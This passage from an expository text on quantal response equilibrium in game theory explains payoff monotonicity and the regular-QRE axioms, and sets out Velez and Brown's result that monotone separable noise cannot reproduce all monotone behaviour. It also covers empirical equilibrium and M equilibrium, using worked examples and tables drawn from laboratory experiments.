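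The noise distribution constructed for the theorem does not satisfy this condition. In the version where the shocks have identical distributions, a shock of $5 on the $1 action can occur together with a shock of $3 on the $2 action, but a shock of $3 on the $1 action never occurs together with a shock of $5 on the $2 action.

Exchangeability is sufficient for payoff monotonicity but not necessary. With only two actions, payoff monotonicity holds if each shock is equally likely to be the larger.

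If a player has three actions with different expected payoffs, monotonicity allows only one of the six orders of popularity, and with five actions it allows only one of 120. Goeree and colleagues call violations of monotonicity a weak form of "anti-rationality" and wrote in 2005 that they knew of no systematic evidence of them. Later experiments include some mild violations. For example, Column players in Selten and Chmura's second game chose Left more than half the time although Right paid slightly more on average. Goeree and colleagues' other reply was to drop the perturbations and impose axioms, including monotonicity, directly on the quantal response functions.

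### When i.i.d. logit rules out little

I.i.d. logit noise with a common λ usually restricts the choice frequencies in a game severely, because they have to lie on a curve. Haile and colleagues accept this but point out that the restriction has little effect in some games. In a symmetric game with two actions, for example, one choice probability describes everyone's behaviour, and varying λ can produce a wide range of values for it.

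Their other example is a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed in 1995. The table shows Row's payoffs, and Column's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A3 against B3. The players are in equivalent positions, with Column's B2, B1 and B3 corresponding to Row's A1, A2 and A3. These are Row's logit equilibrium probabilities when both players have the same λ:

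| λ (per unit of payoff) | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When λ is above about 0.5, players hardly ever choose A2. That leaves only the split between A1 and A3 to explain, and the researcher can pick λ to match it.

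Almost any theory would predict that players avoid A2, because A3 pays more whatever Column does. B3 likewise pays Column more than B1 whatever Row does. A3 is better than A1 for Row whenever Column plays B1 less than one eighth of the time, so under any exchangeable noise, players who rarely choose the dominated actions must choose A3 more often than A1. Haile and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they conclude that logit then adds no significant restriction of its own. If A2 has a frequency of 3 percent, exchangeability requires only that A3 be chosen more often than A1, while logit requires A3 to have at least about two thirds of the choices. But a researcher who found frequencies of 20, 2 and 78 percent for A1, A2 and A3 would learn little from logit's close fit.

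Haile and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers calculate the full range of outcomes their version of the model could produce in each game they study. Readers can then judge whether a good fit was hard to achieve.

### Too strict in other cases

Logit can also be too strict, especially when researchers apply the same noise to several games. Haile and colleagues mention its familiar problems with near-duplicate actions and large payoffs. They also cite several studies in which one distribution did not fit well across games or treatments. In one of these, an auction experiment, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested the assumption of a fixed distribution and rejected it.

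A researcher can respond by estimating a new λ for each treatment, but this weakens the test. Goeree and colleagues describe using the same model for all treatments as the norm, but Haile and colleagues write that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each one. McKelvey and Palfrey re-estimated λ for each experiment, while the traveler's dilemma study used a single value. Haile and colleagues praise that study as a case where one distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and they propose comparisons between games as the best way to test QRE without assuming logit.

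## Replacing the perturbations with axioms

Translation invariance, symmetry and strong substitutability all follow from adding noise to payoffs, but Goeree and colleagues see no economic principle behind any of them. In the same 2005 paper, they therefore drop the perturbations and start from the quantal response functions, calling a function *regular* if it satisfies four axioms. A *regular QRE* is a set of choice probabilities in which every player's probabilities are the regular response to everyone else's.

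### The four axioms

Let Pⱼ(U) be the probability of action j when the list of expected payoffs is U.

- *Interiority*: Pⱼ(U) > 0 for every action and every U. Every data set is then possible, so the zero likelihood problem cannot arise.
- *Continuity*: Pⱼ(U) is continuous and differentiable. Tiny changes in payoffs should not make choices jump, and Brouwer's theorem needs continuity to guarantee an equilibrium.
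- *Responsiveness*: ∂Pⱼ/∂Uⱼ > 0. If an action pays more and the others pay the same, the player chooses it more often.
- *Monotonicity*: if Uⱼ > Uₖ, then Pⱼ(U) > Pₖ(U). This is payoff monotonicity, and without it the axioms would again allow players to favour worse actions.

Responsiveness compares one action's probability under two lists of payoffs, while monotonicity compares the probabilities of two actions under the same list. Neither implies the other. Suppose a logit player with a λ of 1 per dollar imagines an extra $2 on the first action. The player satisfies responsiveness but violates monotonicity, taking the first action 73 percent of the time when it is worth $1 and the second is worth $2. Now suppose the player imagines no extra payoff, the second action is worth nothing, and λ is 1/(1 + U₁²), where U₁ is the first action's payoff. This player satisfies monotonicity because the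 better action is always more likely. But the player takes the first action 62 percent of the time when it is worth $1 and only 52 percent when it is worth $10, which violates responsiveness.

Continuity and monotonicity together imply that equally good actions have equal probabilities. If a player chose one of them more often, a small enough rise in the other's payoff would make it the better action but still the less likely one to be chosen.

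As Melo and colleagues note, separable noise of unlimited range satisfies interiority, continuity and responsiveness, so monotonicity is the only axiom it can violate. Rosenthal's linear rule violates interiority and responsiveness when the payoff gap is large.

In a single game, responsiveness does not restrict choice frequencies. It concerns the slope of a player's response function, but each player faces only one list of expected payoffs, so we observe only one point on that function. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, prove that monotonicity is the only real restriction. If every action has positive probability and each player's actions rank the same by frequency as by expected payoff, the frequencies are an equilibrium for some regular response functions. A researcher can therefore find all the regular QRE of a game by checking inequalities, without solving for a fixed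 point.

### The allowed region in matching pennies

In the lopsided matching pennies game with a prize of X dollars, Row plays Up with probability q and Column plays Left with probability p. Up is worth (X + 3)p − 2 more to Row than Down, and Left is worth 2 − 4q more to Column than Right.

Suppose that X is greater than 1 and Row plays Up less than half the time. Left then gives Column a higher expected payoff than Right, so monotonicity requires Column to play Left more than half the time. But Up gives Row a higher expected payoff than Down whenever p, the probability that Column plays Left, is above 2/(X + 3), which is less than one half. Monotonicity therefore requires Row to play Up more than half the time, which is a contradiction. If Row plays Up exactly half the time, Column is indifferent and plays Left half the time, so Up is again the better action and Row should play it more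 than half the time.

The only remaining possibility is that Row plays Up more than half the time. Right then pays Column more, so p is below one half. Row favours Up, so Up must pay more than Down, which puts p above 2/(X + 3). The allowed outcomes form a rectangle with sides of 1/2 and 1/2 − 2/(X + 3), and its share of all possible outcomes is

½ × (½ − 2/(X + 3)) = (X − 1) / (4X + 12).

At X = 9, the share is 8/48, or one sixth. It is zero at X = 1, where only random play satisfies the axioms, and it approaches one quarter as X grows.

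Ochs's game has a region of the same shape, in which subjects choose Up more than half the time and Left between 20 and 50 percent of the time. The observed frequencies lie inside this region in each of the first three blocks of periods, but not in the last four periods.

Friedman and Gonçalves (2023), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types*, work out the corresponding limits for some two-action games in which each player's private information can take infinitely many values. They use these limits to test QRE without assuming a noise distribution.

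The region alone does not imply that Row plays Up more often as X rises. It allows 90 percent Up and 30 percent Left at X = 9, and 60 percent Up and 30 percent Left at X = 19. Responsiveness, the property behind the own-payoff effect, rules out this combination if the players have the same response functions in both games. It also makes the equilibrium unique, because Row's response rises with p and Column's falls with q, so the two curves cross only once.

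### Response functions that separable noise cannot produce

Many regular response functions do not come from any separable noise. One family generalises Luce's ratio rule:

Pⱼ = g(Uⱼ) / Σₖ g(Uₖ),

where g is any smooth, positive function that rises with the payoff. An exponential g gives logit, and the power law belongs to the family if payoffs are positive. The function g(U) = ln(1 + e^U) also works for negative payoffs. Under this rule, a player takes the better action 71 percent of the time when the payoffs are −$2 and −$1, 62 percent when they are $1 and $2, and 50 percent when they are $101 and $102.

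Differentiating the formula gives

∂Pⱼ/∂Uₖ = −PⱼPₖ g′(Uₖ)/g(Uₖ).

Symmetry therefore requires g′/g to be constant, which is true only when g is exponential, so logit is the only rule in this family that separable noise can generate.

Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, arrive at logit from a different assumption, that people who play several games at once consider each one separately. Under some further mild assumptions, players must then play a Nash equilibrium, a logit QRE or a generalisation of these that allows for attitudes to risk. A logit player who chooses a pair of actions for two unrelated games by their total payoff, U + V, has the same choice probabilities as one who treats the games separately, because e^(λ(U + V)) equals e^(λU) × e^(λV).

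The generalised Luce rule still satisfies strong substitutability, since a rise in one action's payoff takes probability from all the others. Goeree and colleagues also construct a regular rule that does not. It gives three actions the weights

w₁ = e^(U₁) / (1 + U₂² + U₃²)

w₂ = e^(U₂) / (1 + U₁² + U₃²)

w₃ = e^(U₃) / (1 + U₁² + U₂²)

and makes each action's probability its share of the total weight. To check monotonicity, divide P₁ by P₂. The result is h(U₁)/h(U₂), where h(U) = e^U(1 + U² + U₃²). The slope of h is e^U((1 + U)² + U₃²), which is never negative, so the action with the higher payoff has the higher probability. Similar calculations cover the other pairs of actions and responsiveness.

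Suppose that the first action is worth $1 and the second is worth nothing. As the third action's payoff rises, the probabilities are:

| Payoff of third action | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$2 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| −$1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| $0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| $1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

When the third action's payoff rises from −$2 to zero, the first action's probability rises by three percentage points, although its own payoff has not changed. This happens because the square of the third action's payoff appears in the denominators of the first two actions' weights. As that payoff moves towards zero, both denominators shrink, but the first action's shrinks by a larger proportion. The rule also breaks translation invariance, since adding a dollar to each of the payoffs $1, $0 and −$1 raises the first action's probability from 72 to 84 percent.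 The rule is a mathematical example, and Goeree and colleagues offer no evidence that anyone chooses this way.

The extra freedom makes some models harder to interpret. Under separable noise, a researcher can regard players as maximisers with private tastes. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that some regular QRE, including those based on Luce's rule, cannot be understood this way.

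### Paying for precision

Regular response functions form an infinitely large family, so a researcher needs a manageable part of it to estimate anything. One source is the *control cost* model of the game theorist Eric van Damme, in which players make mistakes because avoiding them is costly. A player chooses the probabilities σ₁, …, σ_J to maximise

Σⱼ σⱼUⱼ − Σⱼ f(σⱼ).

The cost f is infinite at a probability of zero, falls to zero at a probability of one, and is smooth and strictly convex. Keeping an action's probability close to zero is therefore very expensive. At the best choice, moving a little probability from action k to action j brings no gain, so

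Uⱼ − Uₖ = f′(σⱼ) − f′(σₖ).

The slope f′ rises with the probability because f is convex, so an action with a higher payoff must have a higher probability. This gives monotonicity, and the infinite cost at zero gives interiority.

No single λ can fit the player who chooses actions worth $1, $2 and $3 with frequencies of 10, 30 and 60 percent. A cost function with slopes of −3, −2 and −1 at those three probabilities fits them exactly, because its slope rises by one for each extra dollar of payoff. Velez and Brown show that a researcher can always find such a function when the frequencies are monotone and positive. They build it from a *spline*, a curve made of simple pieces joined smoothly, so it has a finite number of parameters to estimate.

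A cost curve chosen in this way to fit one game is no more of a test than monotonicity is. It restricts behaviour only when the researcher applies it to other games. Control costs then keep some of the limits of separable noise. Translation invariance holds because the condition above involves only payoff differences, and symmetry holds too. Raising one action's payoff always makes the others less likely. But for some cost functions, an action whose payoff rises takes more probability from another when a third action's payoff is higher, which strong substitutability forbids.

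Logit can also be derived from a cost function. If f(σ) is (1/λ)σ ln σ, the condition becomes the logit formula, Uⱼ − Uₖ = (1/λ) ln(σⱼ/σₖ). Unlike van Damme's function, this one is finite at zero, but its slope there is infinite, so every action still has positive probability. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives logit from a model in which a person must make an effort to carry out an intended choice. The same entropy term can therefore represent either a taste for variety or the effort of avoiding mistakes.

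*Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman 2020) has players buy precision before they choose by logit. Suppose that a precision of λ per dollar costs 5λ² cents. A player whose two actions differ by 10 cents in expected payoff buys a λ of 0.025, and one whose actions differ by $1 buys about 1.5. When the difference is $10, the player buys only about 0.7, because that is enough to prevent nearly every mistake. The same cost function can therefore lead to very different values of λ in different games.

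### Do the axioms allow more outcomes?

A larger set of response functions need not produce a larger set of equilibria in a given game. In matching pennies with X = 9, the axioms allow exactly the outcomes that logit can fit with a separate λ for each player. Goeree and colleagues show that any other i.i.d. noise of unlimited range can fit the same outcomes, given a suitable positive error rate for each player. For example, if Row plays Up 90 percent of the time and Column plays Left 20 percent of the time, logit fits with a λ of about 5.5 for Row and 0.87 for Column.

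According to Velez and Brown, the equivalence holds in every game in which no player has more than two actions. A player with two actions has one payoff gap, and the model has to explain only one choice probability. Monotonicity determines whether that probability is above or below one half, and rescaling the noise can produce any value on that side.

A player with three actions has two payoff gaps and two independent probabilities, so rescaling the noise is not enough to match both probabilities. The researcher could also change the shape of the noise distribution. In 2005, Goeree and colleagues left open whether this would always work, in which case the axioms would allow essentially the same equilibria as monotone separable noise. Velez and Brown later proved that changing the shape does not always work.

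Even with two actions, the equivalence holds only within a single game. If players keep the same response functions across games, a generalised Luce rule and separable noise can predict different behaviour, because adding a constant to a player's payoffs changes behaviour only under the Luce rule.

### Adding symmetry between the players

Friedman and Mauersberger point out that researchers rarely use regular QRE in applications, because its predictions are weak in many games. For example, it allows the outcome with 90 percent Up and 20 percent Left, in which Row takes the better action 90 percent of the time when it earns 40 cents more, while Column does so only 80 percent of the time when it earns $1.60 more. If the experimenter assigned subjects to the two roles at random, there is no obvious reason for Row to be so much more careful.

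Friedman and Mauersberger therefore add three axioms to the original four. Players with the same number of actions share a response function, responses depend only on payoff differences, and the names of the actions do not matter. Individual subjects may still differ as long as the players in both roles come from the same population, because the shared function can be an average over that population. Logit with a common λ satisfies all seven axioms, as does any other model with i.i.d. noise whose distribution is the same for every player.

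When each player has two actions, these axioms mean that the probability of choosing the better action is the same increasing function of the payoff gap for every player. Friedman and Mauersberger prove that a regular QRE satisfies them exactly when players with larger payoff gaps choose their better action more often. In matching pennies with X = 9, Row's gap is larger than Column's when q is less than 3p, and Row takes the better action more often when p + q is greater than 1. The axioms require that these two conditions either both hold or both fail, which reduces the share of allowed outcomes from 16.7 percent to 9.7 percent and excludes the pair of 90 and 20 percent.

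Symmetry also removes some implausible equilibria. Suppose three people can each volunteer, and everyone gains $8 if at least one does. Each person's cost of volunteering is 30 cents with probability 0.9 and $1.50 otherwise. Regular QRE allows low-cost people to volunteer 52 percent of the time and high-cost people 90 percent, although volunteering raises the expected payoff by $1.26 for low-cost people and only 6 cents for high-cost people. Under the symmetry axioms, low-cost people always volunteer more often.

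Friedman and Mauersberger compared the models on 16 laboratory games: Selten and Chmura's twelve and the four that McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey used to test the effect of payoff size. They measured the distance from the observed pair of frequencies to the nearest one that each model allows, and tested whether chance could explain it:

| Model | Average distance | Average share of outcomes allowed | Games that reject the model (5 percent level) |
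|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, common λ | 0.064 | a curve | 11 |
| Symmetric QRE | 0.036 | 7.6% | 6 |
| Regular QRE | 0.009 | 18.3% | 2 |

The average distance for Nash equilibrium was 0.147. Distances have to shrink from logit to regular QRE because each model contains the one before it, so judging the fit also requires the share of possible outcomes that each model allows. Regular QRE allows less than a fifth of them on average, but the observed frequencies fall inside its region, to the precision reported, in 13 of the 16 games. That is good evidence for monotonicity in games with two actions. The two games where the data reject regular QRE are among those to which Selten and Chmura added constants, and one of the two is the second game of the first pair.

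In all four McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey games, the frequencies satisfy the original axioms but break the symmetry between players, with Column less noisy than Row. Friedman and Mauersberger think this is because Column's decision is easier. Column's payoffs are balanced, so Column only has to judge which action Row is more likely to play, while Row has to weigh a large prize against a small chance of winning it. Neither separable noise nor the axioms can represent that difference, because both make choices depend only on expected payoffs, not on how hard those payoffs are to work out.

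## Why separable noise cannot reproduce all monotone behaviour

When a player has at least three actions, monotone separable noise can fail to reproduce outcomes that the axioms allow. Velez and Brown proved this in 2019 and call it a paradox. Economists restrict structural QRE to monotone noise so that it cannot fit every outcome, but this also excludes some monotone behaviour.

### A game that logit cannot fit

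In their example, player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two. With payoffs in dollars and player 1's payoff first, the game is:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| a₂ | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
| a₃ | 5, 1 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 always does better with b₁. Player 1's choice matters only if player 2 plays something else by mistake.

Suppose player 2 plays b₁ 99 percent of the time. Player 1's expected payoffs are then $4.96 from a₁, $4.97 from a₂ and $4.99 from a₃. Velez and Brown consider the case where player 1 chooses these actions 3, 35 and 62 percent of the time, respectively. Both players choose better actions more often, so the outcome is monotone, and it is a regular QRE.

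Logit cannot produce it. The payoff gaps are one cent and two cents, so the probabilities are proportional to 1, r and r³, where r is e^(0.01λ). The share of a₂ is

r / (1 + r + r³) = 1 / (1/r + 1 + r²).

When λ is zero, r is 1 and the share is one third. As r rises above 1, r² grows faster than 1/r shrinks, so the share only falls. These are the closest logit can get:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
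| Velez and Brown's profile | 3% | 35% | 62% |
| Logit, best fit (λ = 57 per dollar) | 12% | 21% | 67% |
| Logit, matching a₁ (λ = 113 per dollar) | 3% | 9% | 88% |

The first two actions imply a λ of about 246 per dollar, and the last two imply a λ of about 29. This player is very good at avoiding the worst action but rather poor at telling the other two apart.

### Six ways to deal three shocks

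Velez and Brown use a six-sided die to show that all exchangeable noise fails in the same way as logit noise, so the failure doesn't come from logit's particular formula.

Exchangeable noise works as if someone drew three numbers and then dealt them to the three actions in random order, with all six orders equally likely. Subtracting the lowest number from all three changes no choice, so the shocks can be 0, x and y, with x smaller than y. The table lists the six orders and the winning action for two sets of shocks, in cents:

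| Shock on a₁ | Shock on a₂ | Shock on a₃ | Winner with 0, 5 and 9 | Winner with 0, 5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | middle | highest | a₃ | a₃ |
| middle | lowest | highest | a₃ | a₃ |
| highest | lowest | middle | a₁ | a₃ |
| middle | highest | lowest | a₂ | a₂ |
| lowest | highest | middle | a₂ | a₃ |
| highest | middle | lowest | a₁ | a₂ |

In the first three orders a₃ has both a higher payoff and a higher shock than a₂, so a₂ can't win. In the fifth, a₂ beats a₃ only if y exceeds x by more than two cents. In the sixth, a₂ beats a₁ only if y exceeds x by less than one cent. These conditions can't both hold, so a₂ wins at most one of these two orders and at most two of the six. Since this is true for every set of three numbers, the total probability of a₂ is at most one third.

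Exchangeable noise can give a₂ up to a third of player 1's choices in this game, but no more. With shocks of 0, 5 and 5.5 cents, the three actions have shares of 0, one third and two thirds. If 9 percent of the draws instead have shocks of 0, 5 and 9 cents, the shares become about 3, 33 and 64 percent. Mixing such draws in other proportions, and adding draws in which all the shocks are tiny, can come arbitrarily close to every monotone outcome in which a₂ has at most a third of the choices. These are two thirds of all monotone outcomes for player 1. Exchangeable noise cannot produce the rest, in which the share of a₂ can approach one half.

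### The proof for all monotone noise

Some monotone noise is not exchangeable, so it might still escape the limit. Velez and Brown exclude this with a proof that uses only monotonicity. It compares player 1's choices at the game's payoffs with choices at three nearby lists of payoffs, under the same noise. The table uses logit with a λ of 57 per dollar as an illustration, and gives payoffs in cents above $4.96:

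| Payoffs of a₁, a₂, a₃ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0, 0, 2 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 22.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| 0, 1, 3 (the game) | 12.1% | 21.3% | 66.6% |

When all three payoffs are equal, monotonicity requires each action to have probability one third. Raising the payoff of a₃ by two cents leaves a₁ and a₂ equally good, so they must stay equally likely. The probability that a₃ gains therefore comes equally from a₁ and a₂. Each loses an amount L, which is 13.8 percentage points in the illustration.

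If we return to equal payoffs and raise a₂ and a₃ by one cent each, the two are equally good, so they must gain the same amount from a₁. This amount, G, is 5.6 points here. G cannot be larger than L, because a₃ is now only one cent ahead of a₁ and competes with a₂ for the draws that a₁ loses. In the previous case, a₃ was two cents ahead and had no competitor.

In the game itself, a₃ is two cents ahead of a₂, which lowers the probability of a₂ by exactly L. a₂ is one cent ahead of a₁, which raises its probability by at most G, because a₃ is now further ahead than when a₂ and a₃ were both one cent up. The probability of a₂ is therefore at most 1/3 − L + G, which is never more than 1/3. In the illustration, this bound is about 25 percent and the actual share is 21 percent.

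In Velez and Brown's game with K actions, the worst action has a payoff of 1, the best has a payoff of 4, and every action in between has a payoff of 2 when player 2 plays b₂. The same steps show that no monotone separable noise gives any middle action a probability above 1/K.

The argument holds only if the payoff gap between the best and middle actions is at least as large as the gap between the middle and worst actions. If the payoffs were 0, 2 and 3 cents, G could exceed L, and logit with a λ of 26 per dollar would give the middle action a probability of 35 percent.

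*The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2023), a later paper that absorbs this one, extends the bound to Harsanyi's noise, which has a separate shock for every combination of actions, provided the noise still gives monotone responses to whatever the other players do. So letting the shocks depend on the other players' actions would not remove the limit, which comes from adding noise with a fixed distribution to the payoffs and choosing the action with the highest total.

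### The two theorems

Velez and Brown call a theory *well-specified* for a kind of behaviour if the theory can generate every instance of that behaviour, and *consistent* with the behaviour if the theory generates nothing else. They prove in their first theorem that if at least one player has three or more actions, no set of structural QRE models is both consistent with payoff monotonicity and well-specified for it.

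Consistency here must hold for every payoff table. A lemma shows that this is equivalent to requiring each player's response function to rank the actions correctly at every list of expected payoffs. If the function misranked the actions at some list, an experimenter could write a game that gives the player exactly those payoffs whatever the others do, and the equilibrium of that game would violate monotonicity.

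The second theorem shows that the gap remains when play is close to a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the Nash equilibria are all the outcomes in which player 2 always plays b₁, whatever player 1 does. In one of them, player 1 plays a₂ 40 percent and a₃ 60 percent of the time. If both players choose at random a tenth of the time, player 1's frequencies become 3, 39 and 57 percent, and player 2 plays b₁ 95 percent of the time. This outcome is monotone, and it approaches the Nash equilibrium as the random choices become rarer. Monotone separable noise can't approach that equilibrium, because it can't raise the share of a₂ above 33 percent. Velez and Brown prove that such a game exists for any number of players and actions, as long as some player has at least three actions.

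According to Velez and Brown, Drew Fudenberg and co-authors showed in 2015 that when a researcher sees choices but not payoffs, noise and control costs explain the same choices with two or three options, but different ones with four or more. In a laboratory game the payoffs are known, so the difference already appears with three options.

### Is the premise fair?

The theorems are consistent with Haile and colleagues' proof that some separable noise can reproduce any frequencies in any one game, including the 3, 35 and 62 percent in this one. For example, Player 1 chooses a₁, a₂ and a₃ with these frequencies if a₁ has a shock of 6 cents with probability 0.03 and about −0.2 cents otherwise, a₂ has a shock of 4 cents with probability 0.36 and about −2.3 cents otherwise, and a₃ has no shock.

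But if all three actions paid the same, this player would still choose them 3, 35 and 62 percent of the time. The noise happens to give monotone play in this game but violates monotonicity in others, so Velez and Brown exclude it. A researcher who has data from one game and never intends to use the noise elsewhere could keep it, but would again have a model that rules out nothing.

The premise assumes monotonicity at every payoff table, but the proof uses it at only three other lists of payoffs, which differ from the game's own by a few cents. If separable noise produces the profile, the same player must choose an equal or worse action more often than monotonicity allows in at least one of these three cases. That seems hard to accept for anyone who believes in monotonicity at all.

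Another option is to drop noise invariance and let the noise distribution change with the payoffs. A researcher could then use ordinary noise when the payoffs are equal and the peculiar kind when they are 0, 1 and 3 cents. But if the researcher could choose the noise freely for each list of payoffs, the model could reproduce any monotone response function, and assuming separable noise would add no further restriction.

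The proof relies heavily on equally good actions being equally likely. Velez and Brown (2019) note in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* that the experimental support for monotonicity concerns actions with different payoffs rather than ties. The lack of evidence on ties does not weaken the theorems, because continuity and monotonicity already imply that equally good actions are equally likely.

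A better objection is that *payoff* monotonicity measures payoffs in money, which, as *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) points out, amounts to assuming that players are risk-neutral. Risk aversion doesn't change the ranking of the actions in this game, since a₃ never pays less than a₂ and a₂ never pays less than a₁, but it can change the limit of one third, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs. With square-root utility, the gaps between $1, $2 and $4 are 0.41 and 0.59, so the limit still holds. With logarithmic utility the gaps are equal, and the limit still just holds. For a player who is more risk averse than that, the middle action is closer in utility to the best one than to the worst, and separable noise can give it more than a third of the choices.

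A model that cannot generate every monotone outcome may still be good. If the missing outcomes never happen, the extra restrictions make the model more informative. Velez and Brown describe a trade-off between restricting a theory and specifying it correctly. They advise researchers who have no reason to expect more than monotonicity to check whether separable noise suits their data before interpreting the estimates.

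### Do people play this way?

The frequencies of 3, 35 and 62 percent are invented. Velez and Brown argue that they are plausible because subjects in similar games often choose dominated actions. Their main example is the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so bidding what the object is worth to them is never worse than any other bid. Yet in experiments that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993 and Shengwu Li in 2017, subjects consistently did this less than 30 percent of the time.

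Mistakes in these auctions cost little, as player 1's do. Suppose the object is worth $6 to a bidder and the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10. A bid of $6 earns $1.80 on average. A bid of $7 changes the outcome only if the rival bids between $6 and $7, and it earns $1.75 on average.

However, frequent dominated bids are not evidence against separable noise. If this bidder chooses among whole-dollar bids from zero to $10 by logit, with a λ of 5 per dollar, he or she bids $6 with a probability of only 28 percent. Evidence against separable noise would be a pattern like the one in the example, where subjects avoid the worst action but hardly distinguish a mediocre one from the best. Neither of the two auction experiments establishes such a pattern.

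An experimenter could look for it by running the game, but the number of choices needed depends on the size of the effect. If subjects chose the three actions 3, 35 and 62 percent of the time, a standard test would need about 3,100 choices by player 1 to reject the limit of one third. If they chose them 2, 48 and 50 percent of the time, about 40 would be enough.

Second-price auctions pose a different problem for monotonicity. In the example, bids of $5 and $7 both earn $1.75, so a monotone bidder would make the two mistakes equally often. Data in which subjects mostly err in one direction would contradict both separable monotone noise and the axioms. In *Empirical bias of extreme-price auctions* (2019), Velez and Brown acknowledge that they found violations of monotonicity in a second-price auction experiment by James Andreoni and co-authors, and they respond with a weaker version of the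 condition. In their own experiment on dissolving a partnership, subjects did tend to choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often.

Velez and Brown describe the general evidence for monotonicity as indirect, since it consists mostly of good fits by models that assume it. Most of these are logit models, which also satisfy the restrictions of separable noise, so their good fits support those restrictions about as much as they support monotonicity.

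### Empirical equilibrium

A researcher who accepts monotonicity but not separable noise can use control costs. A cost function whose slope rises by one cent between probabilities of 0.03 and 0.35, and by two cents between 0.35 and 0.62, reproduces player 1's choices exactly. Other researchers have dropped response functions and kept only the monotonicity inequalities.

Velez and Brown proposed *empirical equilibrium* in 2018 as a way to decide which Nash equilibria are plausible. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of a sequence of monotone outcomes, meaning outcomes in which a player chooses one action more often than another only if it has a higher expected payoff. Velez and Brown prove that these are the same equilibria that regular QRE approaches as players become perfect maximisers.

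Suppose two people each prefer the other's house to their own, and they swap only if both ask to. Neither person asking is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by asking alone. But asking never does worse than not asking and sometimes does better, so in monotone play each person asks at least half the time. Monotone play therefore can't approach the equilibrium in which neither asks, so that equilibrium is not an empirical equilibrium.

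Selten's trembles exclude that equilibrium too, but they also exclude every equilibrium in which someone uses a weakly dominated action, meaning one that never does better than some other action and sometimes does worse. In the paradox game they leave only a₃. Empirical equilibrium allows every mixture in which a₃ is at least as frequent as a₂ and a₂ is at least as frequent as a₁. These make up one sixth of the possible mixtures, and monotone separable noise can approach only two thirds of that sixth.

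The difference has practical consequences for auctions. Velez and Brown describe two bidders who can bid 1, 2 or 3. The object is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second, and both know this. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 2. But the second bidder loses with a bid of either 1 or 2, so they do equally well by choosing between the two at random with equal probability. This is also an empirical equilibrium, and it reduces the seller's average revenue from 2 to 1.5. A seller relying on Selten's criterion would not expect this loss.

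If each bidder thinks every value is possible for the other, the careless bid sometimes loses money, and every empirical equilibrium gives the truthful result. The prediction that these auctions work better when bidders are unsure of each other's values agrees with the experiment by Andreoni and co-authors. Velez and Brown found violations of monotonicity in that same experiment. They call the concept *approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* in the November 2026 revision of this work.

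### Rank-dependent choice and M equilibrium

Some of the economists who developed QRE moved in a similar direction. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues list three objections to QRE: researchers must choose a functional form, the range of forms is so large that the model may not be falsifiable, and the model can usually be solved only numerically. Their alternative needs no λ and requires only that each player's actions rank the same by frequency as by expected payoff. It therefore predicts a set of outcomes instead of a point, and that set includes the profile that separable noise misses.

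*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) also drops the assumption that players know how often the others choose each action. A player's choice frequencies must rank the actions in the same order as their expected payoffs under the player's beliefs, and the others' actual choices must give the same order. In the paradox game, player 1 can believe that b₂ has a probability of 30 percent when it is really 1 percent, because this belief still ranks the three actions correctly. QRE would require a belief of exactly 1 percent.

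Goeree and Louis asked subjects in their experiments for their beliefs as well as their choices. The first experiment used five versions of matching pennies, and Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict the same behaviour in all five. Choices and beliefs differed substantially between the versions, subjects' beliefs differed from each other, and their beliefs did not match actual choices in any version. The results agreed with M equilibrium. Some of this was nearly inevitable, since people will give different answers whenever they are asked for exact probabilities, and a theory that predicts a set is harder to contradict than one that predicts a point.

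The two concepts treat ties differently from empirical equilibrium. M equilibrium restricts a player only when payoffs differ. When neither homeowner asks to swap, both choices are worth the same to each of them, so M equilibrium allows that outcome. Velez and Brown consider this difference essential for choosing among Nash equilibria.

*S Equilibrium* criticises M equilibrium for being too loose about choices and too strict about beliefs. M equilibrium can allow unrealistically large sets of choices even in simple games, yet it requires beliefs to rank every action correctly, including poor ones that hardly anyone would consider. In one game, only a single belief meets this requirement. Subjects in that game met a weaker condition, since their most frequent choice was the best one given their reported beliefs.

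## Testing separable noise by comparing games

M equilibrium and its relatives drop the payoff perturbations. Economists who want to keep them face a problem, because Haile and colleagues proved that noise with an unrestricted distribution can reproduce the choice frequencies of any single game. Noise invariance, the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in two games, addresses this problem. The same distribution then has to explain the results of both games, and some pairs of results are impossible under any distribution.

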